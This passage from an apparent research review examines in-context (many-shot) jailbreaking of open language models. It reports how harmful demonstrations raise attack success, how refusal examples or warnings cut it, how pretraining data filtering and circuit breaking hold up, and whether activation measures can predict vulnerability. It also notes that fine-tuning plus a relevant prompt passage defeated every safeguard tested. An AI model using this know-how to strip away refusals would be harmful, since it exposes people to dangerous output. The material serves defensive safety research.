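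In another test, every demonstration answer began with the same short phrase, which was either neutral or expressed agreement. Llama-3.1-8B copied the phrase in 86.9% of its refusals when it was neutral and in 51.5% when it expressed agreement. Gemma copied the phrase of agreement in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. Llama was therefore learning from the examples even when it refused, whereas in Gemma a refusal seemed to override everything learned from them. Because Llama could open with agreement and still refuse, its refusals do not depend entirely on the first few words.

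### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

If harmful examples push a model towards compliance, examples of refusal should push it back. In Wei and colleagues' test with ten harmful demonstrations, one refusal cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 87% to 59%, and two cut it to 56%. With five harmful demonstrations, the rate fell from 45% to 38% with one refusal and 36% with two. The second refusal had less effect than either equal gradient steps or the mixture theorem, in which every example counts separately, would predict.

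Models also responded differently to the same defence. Against an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, two example refusals cut the success rate from 26% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 43% to 12% for Qwen, but only from 59% to 48% for Vicuna. The defence lowered Vicuna's score on the conversation test MT-Bench only slightly, from 6.68 to 6.59 out of 10. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) also reports that four safety examples brought the average success rate of other attacks on Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral below 10%.

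Chen and colleagues used one fixed example, in which an assistant briefly refuses to help someone get around security checks. The table shows how the example's position affected Llama-3.1-8B's success rate against harmful demonstrations.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
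| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Placing the refusal last also cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate on HarmBench from 39.5% to 3.5%, nearly closing the gap between the two models. This kept working with up to 256 harmful demonstrations. By comparison, versions of Llama-3.1 trained with the MTSA and MUSE methods still answered 28.0% and 25.0% of the HarmBench requests.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it produces a much larger gradient. But the same refusal had little effect at the start of the prompt, so the size of the gradient cannot be the whole explanation. Their formula also does not fit a refusal placed after the harmful request. It describes a shift in the request's activations, but in these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the refusal can alter only the activations of later tokens, including the answer.

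The model may continue from the latest exchange, which is now a refusal. It might also lose track of the harmful request, because another request now follows it. The results on ordinary questions count against this second possibility. Llama-3.1's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, so it could still return to an earlier question. Its rate of wrongful refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen2.5's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on the first and from 1.6% to 3.2% on the second.

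Anil and colleagues cut an attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Their technique, according to Barracuda's *New AI hacking technique* (2024), a security company's account of the research, was to put a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt. The warning contains no refusal or other answer to imitate, so the comparison with training examples does not easily explain why it worked. Its success is easier to explain if the model could still recognise the danger and needed only a reminder to act on it, but the warning may instead have restored recognition that the examples had weakened.

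These defences show that demonstrations don't remove a model's ability to refuse, but people who run an open model themselves can leave out the refusal or the warning.

### When the knowledge is missing

If demonstrations only revive what a model already has, they should fail in models that never learned the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained open models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

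When the prompt did not list the possible answers, the filtered models scored near chance, and adding 16 example questions with answers helped little. Examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they cannot supply a fact missing from both the prompt and the weights.

The filtered models could, however, use information in the prompt that they had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt.

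These results fit the distinction between suppressing a behaviour and removing it. The evidence is indirect, though, because O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction tuning and the tests measured knowledge, not refusal.

Filtering pretraining data did less to reduce models' willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that they were still vulnerable to examples in the prompt.

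### Can activations predict which model is more vulnerable?

No internal measure yet predicts which of two open models will stop refusing after fewer demonstrations. Chen and colleagues' plot shows much the same drift in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, although the two models' success rates differ greatly. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every model they tested, so having one cannot explain why some models resist examples better than others.

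A measure that works within one model may be useless for comparing two models. Guan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B as it wrote its answers. Given one harmful and one harmless answer, the classifier would rate the harmful one more dangerous about 98% of the time. That makes it a good monitor for Qwen2.5-32B, but the same score need not mean the same thing for a model with different activations.

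*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared activations with the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B, but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. A higher score in one model could therefore reflect the choice of token as much as a stronger tendency to refuse.

One way to put models on a common scale would be to measure each against its own typical prompts:

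score = (activity − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average)

Researchers could score each request along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, scaling both scores so that a typical harmful request scores 1 and a typical harmless one scores 0 in every model. They could then track both scores as they added either demonstrations or harmless text of equal length. If the refusal score fell while the harmfulness score stayed near 1, the examples would be restoring compliance even though the model still represented the request as harmful. The change in scores over the first few demonstrations would be a useful predictor only if it predicted how quickly compliance rises in models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure.
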